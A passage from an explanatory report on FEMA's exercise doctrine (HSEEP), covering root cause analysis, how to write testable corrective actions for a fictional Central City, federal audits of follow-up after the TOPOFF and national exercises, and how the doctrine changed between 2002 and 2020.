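4. The procedure still doesn't name one because officials noticed the gap at the tabletop exercise but gave nobody the job of closing it.

An analyst who asks "why" only once will recommend that commanders talk to each other more. Asking a third time leads to a recommendation for a deputy. Asking a fourth time leads to a recommendation that the city change how it follows up on tabletop exercises, which would help with floods as well as chemical incidents. An analyst can always ask "why" again, so a practical place to stop is the last cause that the city has the power to change.

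*Using root cause analysis (RCA) to facilitate corrective actions* cites evidence from a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention study that organizations seldom complete root cause analysis, and gives a lack of guidance as one reason. The guidance in the 2020 doctrine is limited to a definition, a few questions and one example diagram. After-action reports on the 2009 influenza pandemic varied in how far they looked for root causes and in their methods, according to *Learning About After Action Reporting from the 2009 H1N1 Pandemic*.

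Even a completed analysis can lead to a weak remedy. *Rebuilding trust in just culture* describes health care research in which root cause analyses most often led to training and reminders of existing policy. Hospitals rarely redesigned the process that had failed, although redesign is more likely to last. Training is attractive because it is cheap and quick to arrange, and it doesn't require anyone to give up authority.

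### FEMA's sample corrective action

The doctrine's example of a good corrective action addresses almost the same problem. To end the confusion among the organizations that respond to hazardous materials incidents, Central City will hold a seminar on each organization's roles, responsibilities and authorities. The city should finish planning the seminar by September 1, 2020, and by September 15 it should identify everyone it needs to invite.

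FEMA presents this example as a SMART action, the same standard it sets for objectives, but the dates are in the wrong order. Planners can't settle the details of a seminar two weeks before they know who needs to attend. Neither date is for the seminar itself, so the city could meet both deadlines without ever holding it. The example also doesn't name a responsible person.

The more serious problem is that the plan only requires the city to hold the seminar. The city would meet that requirement even if the police and fire chiefs left with the same conflicting beliefs.

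The choice of problem is realistic, however. In *Use of After Action Reports (AARs) to Promote Organizational and Systems Learning*, Savoia, Agboola and Biddinger (2012) analyzed 91 reports on public health responses to the 2009–2010 influenza pandemic and to three hurricanes. Of the 179 statements they found about difficulties in coordinating emergency operations, 42 (23%) concerned confusion over roles and responsibilities, more than any other problem. The share was 26% for the pandemic and 18% for the hurricanes, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.5).

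Of those 42 statements, 19% concerned people who didn't know their own roles well enough, and 14% concerned overlapping roles. A seminar is a reasonable remedy for the first problem, but when two departments claim the same decision, someone with authority over both has to choose between them.

A better version would keep the seminar but make it one step toward a result that an evaluator can observe:

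| Part | FEMA's sample | A version that a later exercise could test |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | Central City | The city's emergency manager |
| What they will do | Hold a seminar on roles, responsibilities and authorities | Have the mayor name a deputy for the evacuation decision, add the deputy to the procedure, and hold a seminar on it for fire and police supervisors |
| Deadlines | Finish planning by September 1 and identify invitees by September 15 | Name the deputy by August 1, hold the seminar by September 15 and test the change by November 30 |
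| How the city will know it worked | Not stated | With the director unavailable, the deputy decides within five minutes of the initial notification, and every resident hears the same instruction |

The director has to be unavailable during the test, because the old procedure works when she is at her desk. Planners should also keep her absence secret from the players. The five-minute limit, like any timeframe, should be based on the hazard. A good result with the day shift doesn't show whether the night shift knows who the deputy is, so the city might repeat the test at night.

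This version is harder to agree on. The police chief can accept a seminar without conceding anything, but he may object to a deputy from another department. If he objects at the after-action meeting, the city will at least know what the real disagreement is.

### When is a corrective action finished?

People often use "done" for four different states of a corrective action:

| State | What it means | Central City's deputy |
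|---|---|---|
| Assigned | A named person has accepted the action and a deadline | The emergency manager agrees to have the mayor name a deputy by August 1 |
| Completed | That person has carried out the steps in the improvement plan | The procedure names the deputy, and supervisors have attended the seminar |
| Implemented | People use the change in their work | Supervisors on every shift call the deputy when they can't reach the director |
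| Validated | A later exercise or real event has shown that the change corrects the fault | The deputy decides in time, and residents hear one instruction |

A city can complete a corrective action on paper without putting it into practice. For example, it might write a new page telling supervisors to call the deputy instead of the director, but the page might sit in a shared folder while supervisors keep calling the director's voicemail. A city can also put a change into practice and find that it doesn't work, for example if supervisors do call the deputy but she lacks the information to decide.

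FEMA writes that corrective actions should be "tracked and continually reported on until completion" and that organizations should have a system "to validate previous corrective actions that were successfully implemented". The doctrine therefore distinguishes completion from validation, but it doesn't define either or specify what evidence would be enough. If the corrective action is a seminar, for example, an official could stop tracking it once the seminar is over.

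FEMA also lets organizations decide which corrective actions need an exercise to validate them. This discretion is reasonable for purchases such as spare batteries, which a city can check by counting, but less so for changes in who makes decisions, because people may understand a change in a classroom and forget it under pressure.

Hospital reviews record corrective actions more often than they record who will carry them out or whether anyone checked the results. *Systematic exploration of local reviews of the care of maternal deaths* covers 140 local reviews of deaths in the UK and Ireland between 2012 and 2014. Of the reviews, 123 (88%) listed actions or lessons, 77 (55%) gave a timeline and a responsible person, and 19 (14%) included an audit. Some hospitals may have checked their changes without mentioning it in the review.

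California regulators expect more follow-up. *Rates of Serious Surgical Errors in California and Plans to Prevent Recurrence* found that 119 of 129 hospital improvement plans (92%) included monitoring whether staff followed the policy. Direct observation of staff competence with a new tool or skill was much less common, at 31%. An exercise is better suited to testing how well staff can carry out a policy than whether they routinely follow it.

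Asking participants is an inexpensive way to check whether recommended actions have been implemented. Three months after reviews of the COVID-19 response at Dutch ports and airports, organizers sent participants a questionnaire about each recommended action, according to *Evaluating intra-action reviews at points of entry*. Central City could email similar questions to its police and fire departments. The answers would show what people believe they have changed, but the city would still need an exercise to find out whether the changes work.

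### Why the same lessons return

The best-known study of recurring lessons covers real disasters and deliberately excludes exercises. For *Lessons We Don't Learn*, Donahue and Tuohy (2006) reviewed reports on large incidents from the previous two decades and held a one-day discussion with 11 experienced incident managers. They found five recurring problems: uncoordinated leadership, failed communications, weak planning, resource shortages and poor public relations. Reports on Hurricane Andrew in 1992, the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the September 11 attacks and Hurricane Katrina all described trouble with command.

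The managers thought agencies often mistake writing a report for learning from it. An agency identifies a fault, devises a new procedure and considers the problem solved, but doesn't practice the procedure enough for it to become a habit. In the next emergency, people go back to what they used to do. Political support also fades quickly, and by the time a report appears, leaders may have turned to other matters or left office.

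This evidence is limited because Donahue and Tuohy did not use formal coding, and a category as broad as "communications" will fit almost any large disaster. If New Orleans in 2005 repeated mistakes made in Oklahoma City in 1995, that would be a failure to spread lessons between cities, which requires a different remedy from a failure to learn within one. But an Oklahoma City chief told Donahue and Tuohy that his own department had the same problems again in its next major incident.

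Savoia and colleagues used a more careful method, in which two reviewers coded each report independently. They found many recommendations too general to act on, such as an agency's call to "create a robust crisis emergency response communication plan". Many reports also lacked root cause analysis or specific examples of what went wrong. One useful exception traced slow public information to an approval process that was the same in an emergency as on an ordinary day. It suggested writing and approving messages in advance, which might have helped Central City's duty officer send her alert sooner.

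The 91 reports came from a federal repository for lessons learned, and the agencies that contribute to it may be unusual. *Public Health Response Systems In-Action* covers local health departments' responses to more than 120 incidents. In that study, 80% of participants said their department had written some kind of report, but departments had shared a summary through the repository for only 2% of events.

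More recent work has not settled how good the typical report is. *Getting the most from after action reviews to improve global health security* (Stoto, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) cites an analysis of 24 reports that found that methods varied widely and that there was a large gap between practice and published standards. A National Academies committee commissioned its own quality assessment of the reports it was using because it had doubts about their rigor, detail and validity. *After-action reviews for emergency preparedness and response to infectious disease outbreaks*, which covers 2015 to 2021, screened 86 records and could analyze only eight.

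*Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* (Birkland, 2009) argues that officials often produce "lessons learned" documents to prove that someone in authority has "done something", rather than to address the real causes of a disaster or its solutions. If that is right, better training for report writers won't help much, because a report has served its purpose as soon as officials publish it. Money and practice time would make a real difference if the incident managers are right that the problem is a lack of time or skill.

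Each explanation could be true of some reports, and it is difficult to tell which applies from the text alone. The corrective actions give some indication. An official who mainly wants to show activity can safely promise a seminar, but has little reason to promise a test that the city might fail. But Birkland writes in a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network (2013) that real learning can happen after a disaster if people structure investigations to avoid predictable pitfalls.

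Organizations can also forget lessons they have learned. University of Colorado Denver's *Study examines why organizations repeat big mistakes* (2016) describes a model based on NASA's Challenger and Columbia disasters. In the model, an organization concentrates on safety after a crisis, but its attention gradually returns to efficiency and innovation until another crisis occurs. This suggests that even a validated corrective action can stop working over time. For example, Central City's deputy may retire, and the fire department may hire 20 people who never attended the seminar.

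There is better evidence that discussing performance helps. Stoto and colleagues cite a review of 46 studies in which debriefs and after-action reviews improved measured performance by about 25% on average compared with a control group. They also cite a study in which Israeli soldiers on a navigation course benefited more from reviewing both successes and failures than from reviewing failures alone, which supports FEMA's practice of recording strengths. But these studies mostly cover people discussing their own performance, which is closer to a hotwash than to a report edited by several agencies. Stoto and colleagues knew of no systematic research on the effect of such reviews in public health emergencies.

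In one promising case, a review of Madagascar's 2017 plague outbreak led to 23 priority improvements, and a year later the number of cases had fallen by about 90%. Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway, because an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a milder one.

### Protecting candor

Officials have a serious argument for keeping these reports private. Donahue and Tuohy's incident managers said that agencies remove details from their reports because they fear punishment, which leaves the text too vague to use. Reports on exercises have the same problem, since officials too often describe successes and leave out faults. Savoia and colleagues suspect that agencies worry about state and federal authorities using the reports to hold them accountable. A police captain who expects her statements to be used in a lawsuit will probably not volunteer that she ordered an evacuation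 without authority.

Donahue and Tuohy propose a national reporting system whose reports would be exempt from Freedom of Information Act requests. The law would also restrict the use of reports in lawsuits, regulatory enforcement and personnel decisions. They point to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots, mechanics and others send confidential reports of unsafe incidents. The Federal Aviation Administration has committed not to use those reports against the people who submit them.

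Anonymity is easier to protect in aviation, which has so many pilots that analysts can study a near miss without revealing who was flying. Central City has only one public health director, so removing her name from the report won't hide her identity.

Secrecy also removes public pressure to change. Donahue and Tuohy's best example of rapid learning was heavily publicized. After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School, police admitted they had handled it badly, frightened parents demanded action, and SWAT teams across the country changed their procedures within 18 months. Firefighters took five years to establish teams for rescuing trapped colleagues, although many in the field knew they needed them. Public pressure was only part of the difference, since the new police procedure also went out to every department through a national law enforcement network.

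*Learning About After Action Reporting from the 2009 H1N1 Pandemic* concludes that reports can serve both accountability and improvement, but that each purpose requires a different focus and methods. It also suggests holding health departments accountable for analyzing root causes and making the improvements that follow. Officials would then face criticism for failing to correct a fault rather than for admitting it.

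Agencies could also change who does the analysis. In *A Peer Assessment Approach for Learning from Public Health Emergencies*, Piltch-Loeb, Nelson and colleagues (2014) developed and tested a method in which health departments ask peers from elsewhere to analyze a critical incident. A fire chief from another city has no stake in whether Central City's police or firefighters were right, but he may be lenient with colleagues who will later review him.

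Central City could publish the corrective actions with their current status and keep the evaluators' notes confidential, since residents don't need to know which police officers were involved. Residents would learn that the city had no deputy for the evacuation decision, when it named one, and whether an exercise has tested the change.

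## What audits found about corrective actions

Publishing the status of corrective actions helps only if someone keeps it up to date. Between 2009 and 2014, the inspector general of DHS, who investigates the department from within, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked whether this was happening for the largest US exercises. They found long lists of corrective actions and very little evidence that anyone had tested the results.

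### An exercise series without follow-up

The earliest of these audits, the DHS Office of Inspector General's *DHS Efforts To Address Lessons Learned in the Aftermath of Top Officials* (2009), covers Top Officials, or TOPOFF, a series of national terrorism exercises for senior officials that began in 2000. Inspectors examined whether DHS identified, shared and dealt with the faults these exercises revealed. They interviewed officials, read the records and watched TOPOFF 4 in October 2007, which simulated attacks with radiological devices (bombs that scatter radioactive material) in Portland, Phoenix and Guam.

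Before 2007, agencies were not required to plan corrective actions after a TOPOFF exercise. The report on TOPOFF 3, held in April 2005, only informed them of problems and encouraged them to improve. Some of these problems recurred later that year in the response to Hurricane Katrina, and again in TOPOFF 4.

Confusion about the national system of terrorism threat levels persisted through three exercises. After TOPOFF 2 in 2003, participants were unsure what each level required them to do, and evaluators found the same problem in 2005 and 2007. FEMA's exercise managers told the inspectors that the remedy required policy decisions beyond their authority, so another exercise could not have resolved the confusion. The White House's Homeland Security Council eventually made the issue a priority, but by the time of the audit it had not decided whether to track the work in FEMA's system.

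FEMA started the Corrective Action Program in 2007. It had nine steps. Participants had to agree on corrective actions within 30 days of the exercise, and interagency committees had to rank them within 60 days and assign them within 90. Each responsible agency then had to write a plan with milestones, have it reviewed, carry it out, validate the result and report on it.

Agencies received their corrective actions from TOPOFF 4 at least 11 months after the exercise instead of three, because one committee did not rank the actions until June 2008 and another did not review them until September. Some departments had not named a representative to the first committee by the time the exercise ended, although the Secretary of Homeland Security had written to them about it ten weeks before the exercise began. In March 2009, FEMA's database still contained no updates on the corrective actions, and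 the program had not produced the required progress reports.

The after-action report was also late. HSEEP allowed 60 days for such a report at the time. Exercise staff sent this one to a White House committee in March 2008, and a year later DHS still had not approved its release. FEMA circulated three short summaries and a public version, and it held a conference for state officials on the lessons. It invited 56 states and territories, and 26 took part.

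The inspectors also had doubts about the observations behind the corrective actions. More than 650 people evaluated TOPOFF 4, but some agencies chose evaluators so late that those evaluators got only a shortened course the day before. Evaluators at two sites said they didn't have a good grasp of what they were supposed to evaluate. If evaluators misunderstood what they saw, an agency could complete a corrective action without fixing the real fault.

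The DHS Office of Inspector General made ten recommendations, including three about the Corrective Action Program. Those three were for FEMA to tell the White House what was obstructing the program, ask the White House to remind agencies of their duties, and write specific controls into the program's plan. FEMA agreed with all ten recommendations and promised details within 90 days, so the inspectors left them open.

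### Fifty-four corrective actions and a different threat

A House committee also wanted to know what DHS had changed because of TOPOFF 4. For its 2010 report, *FEMA's Implementation of Recommendations from Top Officials 4*, the DHS Office of Inspector General compared the corrective actions from TOPOFF 4 with the plans for National Level Exercise 2009, the next exercise in the renamed series. Inspectors watched that exercise in July 2009 and interviewed the FEMA officials who had designed it.

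TOPOFF 4 had produced 54 corrective actions:

| Subject | Corrective actions |
|---|---|
| Recovery | 19 |
| Response | 12 |
| Radiological events | 12 |
| Terrorism prevention and protection | 10 |
| Outside the exercise's scope | 1 |

Planners built ten of the 54 corrective actions into the 2009 exercise. Most of the others did not fit because the planners had changed the threat. Players in 2009 had to keep terrorists from entering the country, with particular attention to the southwest border. It was the first major exercise devoted entirely to prevention and protection. It had no response or recovery component and involved no radioactive material, so players could not test a plan for cleaning up such material.

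FEMA made the change because earlier national exercises had dealt almost entirely with response and law enforcement and had neglected prevention and intelligence. Officials thought varying the threat from year to year would test every part of the preparedness system over time. If they had repeated the radiological attack scenario until every corrective action worked, the country might have gone years without a national exercise on anything else.

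Overlapping schedules also made retesting harder. Planners were working on the 2009, 2010 and 2011 exercises at the same time, along with several smaller ones. Participants worried that this left little chance to use the lessons of one exercise in the next.

The ten corrective actions that planners did include were mostly about communication and management:

| Capability | What the corrective actions asked agencies to do |
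|---|---|
| On-site incident management | Use national scenario guidance in regional planning, training and exercises |
| Public information and warning | Consider web conferencing and chat rooms; evaluate suggestions on managing information; investigate email lists that are easy to change; consider ways for public affairs officials to coordinate across jurisdictions; write guidance on strategic communication and form a team for it |
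| Emergency operations center management | Align meeting and reporting schedules; consider who attends senior meetings and how to record decisions; clarify the roles of private and nongovernmental organizations; create a process for including them in national exercises |

Five of the ten corrective actions call only for considering, evaluating or investigating something. An agency could complete "consider web conferencing" by discussing it and deciding against it. The 2009 exercise provided some evidence on that action, because participants relied on web conferencing and chat rooms throughout. For most of the others, the inspectors explained why the exercise was a suitable test but didn't give the result.

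FEMA officials said that other agencies were addressing some of the remaining issues. The Department of Energy's Empire 09 simulated a radiological device exploding in a city, and the Environmental Protection Agency's Liberty RadEX 2010 dealt with long-term recovery from such an explosion. These exercises were well suited to testing the 12 radiological and 19 recovery actions. But the inspectors didn't match individual corrective actions to either exercise, so the two could have tested all 31 or only a few.

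Planners can more easily change the hazard every year and still retest old fixes if they separate corrective actions that depend on the hazard from those that don't. Central City could use a flood exercise to test both its new deputy for evacuation decisions and its shared radio channel. Testing the decontamination station requires a chemical release scenario, but a drill for one crew would cover much of that test.

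FEMA's planners did something similar in 2009 when they selected communication and management issues that mattered as much in a border exercise as in a radiological attack. But the inspectors describe no schedule for testing the other 44 actions, and without one, actions put off for later testing can easily go untested.

### Nobody with the power to insist

FEMA entered corrective actions into its database after each national exercise, but each agency decided for itself what to do about them. The DHS Office of Inspector General found no law or executive order that explicitly required agencies to follow the program's rules on corrective actions.

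Some agencies had not named anyone to oversee their corrective actions. When the person responsible left, the agency often didn't name a replacement. FEMA managers explained that running the exercise got more emphasis than correcting the problems it revealed. This is understandable, since an exercise has a fixed date and thousands of participants, while a corrective action can slip by a month without anyone outside the agency noticing.

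The inspectors recommended reporting regulations that would require federal agencies to name a responsible person and update the database regularly. FEMA agreed that oversight mattered but didn't want a regulation. It proposed working with the White House on something like a presidential directive. This was a reasonable choice because the White House, unlike FEMA, can give orders to cabinet departments. The inspectors accepted the idea but kept the recommendation open until they saw what FEMA and the White House produced.

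FEMA also asked for a change to a heading in the draft audit, which said that all the TOPOFF 4 corrective actions were not "incorporated" into the 2009 exercise. FEMA thought this misrepresented the section and suggested "relevant" instead, which the published heading uses. The change makes the gap seem smaller than it was, because a plan for cleaning up radiation still needed testing even if it was irrelevant to a border exercise.

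### FEMA's own unfinished work

A year later, the DHS Office of Inspector General's *National Level Exercise 2011* (2011) described federal participation in a simulated earthquake in the central United States. It is not an evaluation, but it gives an early account of a faster way to handle problems found in exercises. Right after the exercise in May, FEMA asked every participating state, region and federal agency to name three problems. It combined the answers into one list, and the problems went to the agencies responsible. FEMA officials called this a major step forward, but by September the agencies had not sent the White House's National Security Staff any recommendations for solving them.

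Two federal agencies had also neither joined the main exercise nor simulated their role, although the rules required them to do one or the other. FEMA officials didn't know whether the real tornadoes and floods that spring were the reason. They expected the exercise program for 2013 to 2018 to include stronger measures to hold agencies accountable for taking part.

The next audit covered corrective actions that FEMA itself had to complete after the 2007 and 2009 exercises. FEMA had finished fewer than 40% of them at the time of the review, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2012). FEMA also had not validated its corrective actions. The audit came out in September 2012, nearly five years after the first exercise and three years after the second.

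FEMA's lack of authority over other departments can't explain this result. *FEMA's Management of Corrective Actions and Lessons Learned from National-Level Exercises* (2012), by the DHS Office of Inspector General, attributes it to management. FEMA had no clear guidance for tracking its corrective actions and had not ranked them by importance. The inspectors recommended that FEMA's steering committee for exercises meet regularly, that FEMA issue a manual setting out who does what, and that FEMA validate completed corrective actions through exercises or real events. FEMA accepted all three recommendations and said a new policy would cover validation.

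The manual was meant to bring together the Corrective Action Program and FEMA's other system, the Remedial Action Management Program, which covered disasters as well as exercises. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2011) had noted that the remedial program's staff kept a database, monitored unresolved issues and published a monthly report, but had no oversight of regional offices' work on the program. In an audit of that program, the inspector general urged FEMA to hold an after-action review for every disaster, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*.

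Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, responded to the 2012 audit in the committee Democrats' *FEMA National Level Exercises Lessons Not Realized* (2012): "Unless revealed problems are fixed, the exercise has had little long term value." Thompson underrates the practice participants get, though that practice doesn't correct faults in a plan.

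### What "closed" meant in 2014

Two years later, the numbers looked much better. For GAO's *Emergency Preparedness* (2014), auditors asked five federal departments how many corrective actions they had closed after the 2010 national exercise, which simulated an attack with an improvised nuclear device, and the 2011 earthquake exercise. They also asked about Hurricane Sandy, which struck in October 2012. These were the answers as of November 2014:

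| Department | 2010 exercise | 2011 exercise | Hurricane Sandy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | 2 of 4 | 27 of 29 | 8 of 10 |
| Energy | None assigned | 8 of 8 | 7 of 9 |
| Health and Human Services | 3 of 3 | 22 of 22 | 22 of 44 |
| Homeland Security | 90 of 94 | 14 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Justice | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 21 of 25 |
| Total | 98 of 104 | 73 of 75 | 63 of 102 |

The departments had closed 171 of 179 corrective actions from the exercises (96%), but only 62% of those from Hurricane Sandy. This is probably partly because Sandy was the most recent of the three events. For Sandy, every department except Health and Human Services also reported on only one component, such as FEMA for Homeland Security.

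Homeland Security's count of 104 closed exercise actions out of 108 and the 2012 figure of under 40% measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that FEMA had solved the problem. The 2012 figure counts completed actions, while GAO's "closed" also includes actions that events had made unnecessary and actions a department had declined to carry out. GAO often couldn't tell these apart because officials didn't consistently enter enough detail in FEMA's database. The departments also reported their own results, which GAO did not independently verify.

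Some closed actions had led to real changes. In the 2010 exercise, senior leaders spent a long time debating what should happen when National Guard troops move between state and federal control. The Defense Department held working sessions on the subject for two years and issued a formal instruction in July 2013. The Energy Department's remedy for poor information on fuel supplies during Sandy was also listed as closed, but the department described a mapping platform that "will allow" staff to combine their data, which suggests that the work was still under way.

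Departments also had some control over which corrective actions they had to close. After the 2010 exercise, FEMA's report listed 121 specific corrective actions, of which 104 went to these five departments and ten to the White House. After the 2011 exercise, FEMA identified areas for improvement and left the departments to write their own corrective actions, so they could choose ones they expected to finish. They closed 97% of these, slightly more than the 94% closed the year before.

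FEMA couldn't have compiled GAO's table itself. The Departments of Defense, Energy and Justice told GAO they didn't use FEMA's database because they preferred their own methods. Defense had a separate system that didn't connect with FEMA's, Energy had senior staff monitor progress case by case, and Justice used a committee that met monthly. Health and Human Services updated FEMA's database after the 2010 exercise but not after the 2011 one, because FEMA hadn't entered any other department's actions that year.

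FEMA didn't ask the National Security Council for the status of corrective actions because, according to FEMA officials, the council was responsible for overseeing them across the government. But the officials also said the council never formally assigned the 17 corrective actions recommended in its own report on Hurricane Sandy.

GAO recommended that FEMA work with other agencies to report regularly on the status of corrective actions from national exercises and real disasters. FEMA already published an annual report on the nation's preparedness, but other departments had contributed only anecdotal examples of progress. DHS agreed with the recommendation.

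### What became of the remedies

Auditors and FEMA tried hardest to make up for FEMA's lack of authority over other agencies. In April 2009, GAO recommended that FEMA either require agencies to use its database or make them submit status reports. FEMA added the database requirement to the exercise program's plan in June 2012. More than two years later, three of the five departments still weren't using the database, and FEMA officials said they couldn't compel them.

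GAO did mark another recommendation from the same 2009 report "Closed – Implemented". FEMA had told GAO in January 2012 that the National Security Staff was committed to tracking corrective actions from exercises for the most senior officials, and that the process was being added to the exercise program's plan. The 2014 findings show that a closed recommendation, like a corrective action that no one has validated, is little evidence of what happened afterward.

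Staff turnover should be easier to deal with. The 2010 audit called for a named contact in every agency, but that contact may leave. An agency could instead assign the corrective action to a post, so that the next person in the post takes it over. By 2014, FEMA was sending quarterly reminders to the corrective action officers in each part of DHS. DHS closed nearly all its corrective actions from exercises, though GAO didn't test whether the reminders were the reason.

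Agencies did not always start the corrective actions they ranked as high priority. FEMA led a plan to improve the response to an improvised nuclear device, and its working groups proposed over 300 actions to close 136 gaps. By September 2013, the groups had set priorities and reported work under way on 14 gaps, but nobody had started the corrective actions for another 31 high-priority gaps. One of those 31 concerned ways to contain radioactive contamination in cities, and the plan identified no project to address it. For the 14 gaps where work had begun, the plan gave no specific completion dates, interim milestones or funding needs. GAO recommended adding these details.

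Validation had been a step in the Corrective Action Program since 2007, and the inspector general recommended it again in 2012. FEMA promised a policy in response, but GAO's figures from 2014 can't show whether it worked, because they don't reliably separate the actions that departments carried out from those they dropped. The figures therefore also can't show which actions would hold up in another exercise.

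The audits paid the least attention to changing scenarios. In 2010, FEMA said it was making progress in building corrective actions into the objectives of its exercise program. This approach is promising because an objective stays on the evaluators' forms even if the hazard changes. None of the later audits followed a set of corrective actions through several exercises to see whether they were built into the objectives.

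### How far the findings reach

These audits concern a few very large federal exercises, and Central City's difficulties may be different. Its mayor can order the fire and police chiefs to carry out a corrective action, while FEMA can't give such an order to the Department of Energy. But the mayor probably has no such power over a private hospital or the county, so a fault involving them could remain uncorrected for the same reason. Staff turnover could be worse in a city where one person manages every exercise. The auditors did not measure either effect.

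The audits also didn't measure whether corrective actions made people safer. A department that closed half of its corrective actions, starting with the worst problems, might have improved safety more than one that closed 90% but left out the most important. To measure the effect on safety, auditors would have to track particular faults from an exercise to a later disaster and compare agencies that had corrected them with agencies that had not.

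The findings are also old. The latest figures are from November 2014, and the exercises took place between 2007 and 2011. The findings are good evidence that a corrective action program can exist for years without producing reliable results, but they don't show how well FEMA or other agencies follow up today.

A city can check its own record more cheaply than a federal auditor could. Someone from outside the departments concerned could choose ten closed corrective actions at random and ask staff on duty to demonstrate each one. The city should reopen any that the staff can't demonstrate.

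## How the doctrine was revised from 2002 to 2020

In 2012, the DHS inspector general was asking FEMA for clearer rules on corrective actions, while DHS was preparing a looser edition of the doctrine. In its fact sheet on the revision, DHS promised an "emphasis on flexibility rather than compliance", whereas in the 2007 edition it had tried to get everyone to run exercises the same way.

### Manuals for terrorist attacks

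The first volumes dealt with terrorism because that was Congress's concern when it started paying to help state and local responders prepare. The preface to DHS's March 2003 copy of Volume I begins with 1998, when Congress expressed concern about a catastrophic chemical or biological attack and authorized the Attorney General to help these responders obtain training, equipment and exercises.

DHS's Office for Domestic Preparedness (ODP) published the HSEEP manuals. In *ODP Information Bulletin*, its acting director, Andrew Mitchell, described the program as one of "financial and direct support" to states and localities and said the series would cover "terrorism threat- and performance-based exercises". An early version of the first manual, *HSEEP Volume I*, explains that states had assessed their risks and needs, and that DHS offered grants and direct help to meet those needs. The May 2004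 revision still opened with the national priority of preventing terrorist attacks.

Central City's leaking tank would have been a poor fit for this program, because the city might have had to change the accident to sabotage to hold the exercise with federal money. The decontamination crew would still wash patients the same way, but the police would spend the morning looking for a suspect.

### One method after Katrina

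By 2007, DHS had to fit several new federal policies into the doctrine. President George W. Bush's 2003 preparedness directive had called for a national exercise program and measurable preparedness targets. The federal government had also adopted a national response plan, a common system for managing incidents and a Target Capabilities List.

Hurricane Katrina gave DHS another reason to standardize exercises. The February 2006 federal report on the hurricane response recommended HSEEP as the common method "across all levels of government". DHS quoted this recommendation in the 2007 edition, called its guidance "a national standard for exercises", and asked users to make every effort to keep the terms and processes consistent.

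In the same edition, DHS dropped the requirement that scenarios involve terrorism and said the method could also be used for natural and technological disasters. Central City could now exercise for an ordinary leak, as long as it used the standard method. DHS noted that the fundamentals of designing and evaluating an exercise had not changed, which suggests that they had never depended much on terrorism.

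The 2007 text was stricter about follow-up than the current one. DHS described the planning workshop as annual, while FEMA now calls it periodic. Exercise managers were supposed to publish progress reports that highlighted late corrective actions, and organizations were supposed to validate their corrective actions in later exercises. Under the 2020 edition, organizations decide which corrective actions need that validation. Even while the 2007 text was in force, TOPOFF 4's corrective actions went without updates in FEMA's database.

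### Flexibility in 2013

The 2013 edition followed PPD-8, President Obama's 2011 preparedness directive, and adopted its vocabulary. But two of the edition's ideas, the progressive approach and the "whole community," already appear in FEMA's base plan for national exercises, in a file dated March 18, 2011, twelve days before Obama signed PPD-8.

FEMA replaced the 2007 volumes with a single six-chapter document, *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP) April 2013 Revision* (2013). In the 2012 fact sheet, DHS had given its reasons for the main changes. The last column of this table applies them to Central City.

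| Planned change | DHS's reason | Effect in Central City |
|---|---|---|
| The number of planning meetings depends on the exercise's complexity | Simple exercises need less preparation | Officials can plan a seminar without the full set of meetings |
| After-action reports have no standard deadline | Organizations get more discretion, and the doctrine can't conflict with the terms of a grant | The city follows its grant's deadline or chooses its own |
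| Organizations write a short report on urgent problems within seven days | Some problems can't wait for the full report | The mayor learns within a week that nobody could decide on the evacuation |
| Planners consider modeling and simulation | These can save money and add realism | A model of the chemical cloud replaces a guess |

DHS had a sensible reason for dropping the report deadline, since a city with two conflicting deadlines will have to miss one. But a city without a grant may now have no outside deadline. The seven-day report partly makes up for this, but the doctrine encouraged it without requiring it.

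DHS also planned to stop sorting exercises into discussion-based and operations-based categories, because it thought naming each type of exercise separately would be simpler. The next edition kept the two categories, and FEMA's summary of it, *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP) 2020 Revision* (2020), calls the distinction important and says the agency has clarified it.

Timothy Riecker, the practitioner who objected to the 2013 advice on "mastery", also criticized other parts of the guidance of those years. Riecker (2020), in *NEW*, wrote that organizations often "ignored or phoned in" the training part of their multi-year plans. He found it awkward to organize exercise planners like an emergency response team, as the doctrine suggested, although he knew others who did so successfully. He also thought the phrase "elected and appointed officials" excluded businesses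 and nonprofit groups, and that such officials often took no part in the work.

### The 2020 edition

FEMA dealt with all three complaints in the 2020 edition. According to NACCHO's *FEMA Seeks Feedback on Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program HSEEP Doctrine*, a notice from the national association of local health departments, FEMA took suggestions from July 1 to August 15, 2019, and comments on a draft from October 1 to 21. It released the edition on February 5, 2020, and announced it in *NIMS Alert 03-20* (2020). FEMA's stated aim was for the doctrine and the training course to keep meeting the needs of the people who use them.

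The main practical change was the Integrated Preparedness Plan. In 2007, DHS had warned organizations not to schedule exercises without considering their plans and equipment purchases. In 2020, FEMA added those plans and purchases to the schedule itself. FEMA said this would allow "a more deliberate approach" to planning several years ahead.

FEMA replaced the term "elected and appointed officials" with "senior leaders" to cover all decision makers. It also dropped the emergency-response structure for planning teams so that organizations could staff them more freely.

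Of the changes, Riecker liked the integrated plan most. He worried that people could easily "miss or dismiss" it because it appeared only in the exercise doctrine, and he suggested making it a condition of a federal grant. He was writing on the day of the release, before anyone had used the new text. The plans from Richmond, Washington, Indiana, Oregon and California show that some governments adopted it, but not how many others ignored it.

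That year's National Level Exercise might have given the new edition an early trial, but according to the Congressional Research Service, FEMA canceled most of the exercise because of the demands of COVID-19.

The table below traces three ideas through the last three editions. The 2013 phrases come from the government's own summaries of that edition.

| Idea | 2007 | 2013 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
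| What counts as a capability | An item on the federal Target Capabilities List | One of the "core capabilities" in the National Preparedness Goal | A core capability, or an organization's own "relevant capabilities" |
| How strictly exercise types follow one another | "building-block approach" | "an increasing level of complexity" | "does not always imply a linear progression" |
| How far users may adapt the method | "a national standard for exercises" | "flexibility rather than compliance" | "encouraged to apply and adapt" |

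### Making room for new hazards

The doctrine has not required exercises to address any particular hazard since 2007, so Central City could schedule one on a hazard nobody has seen before without waiting for a new edition. Since 2020, FEMA has also told organizations outside the federal list to use their own capabilities.

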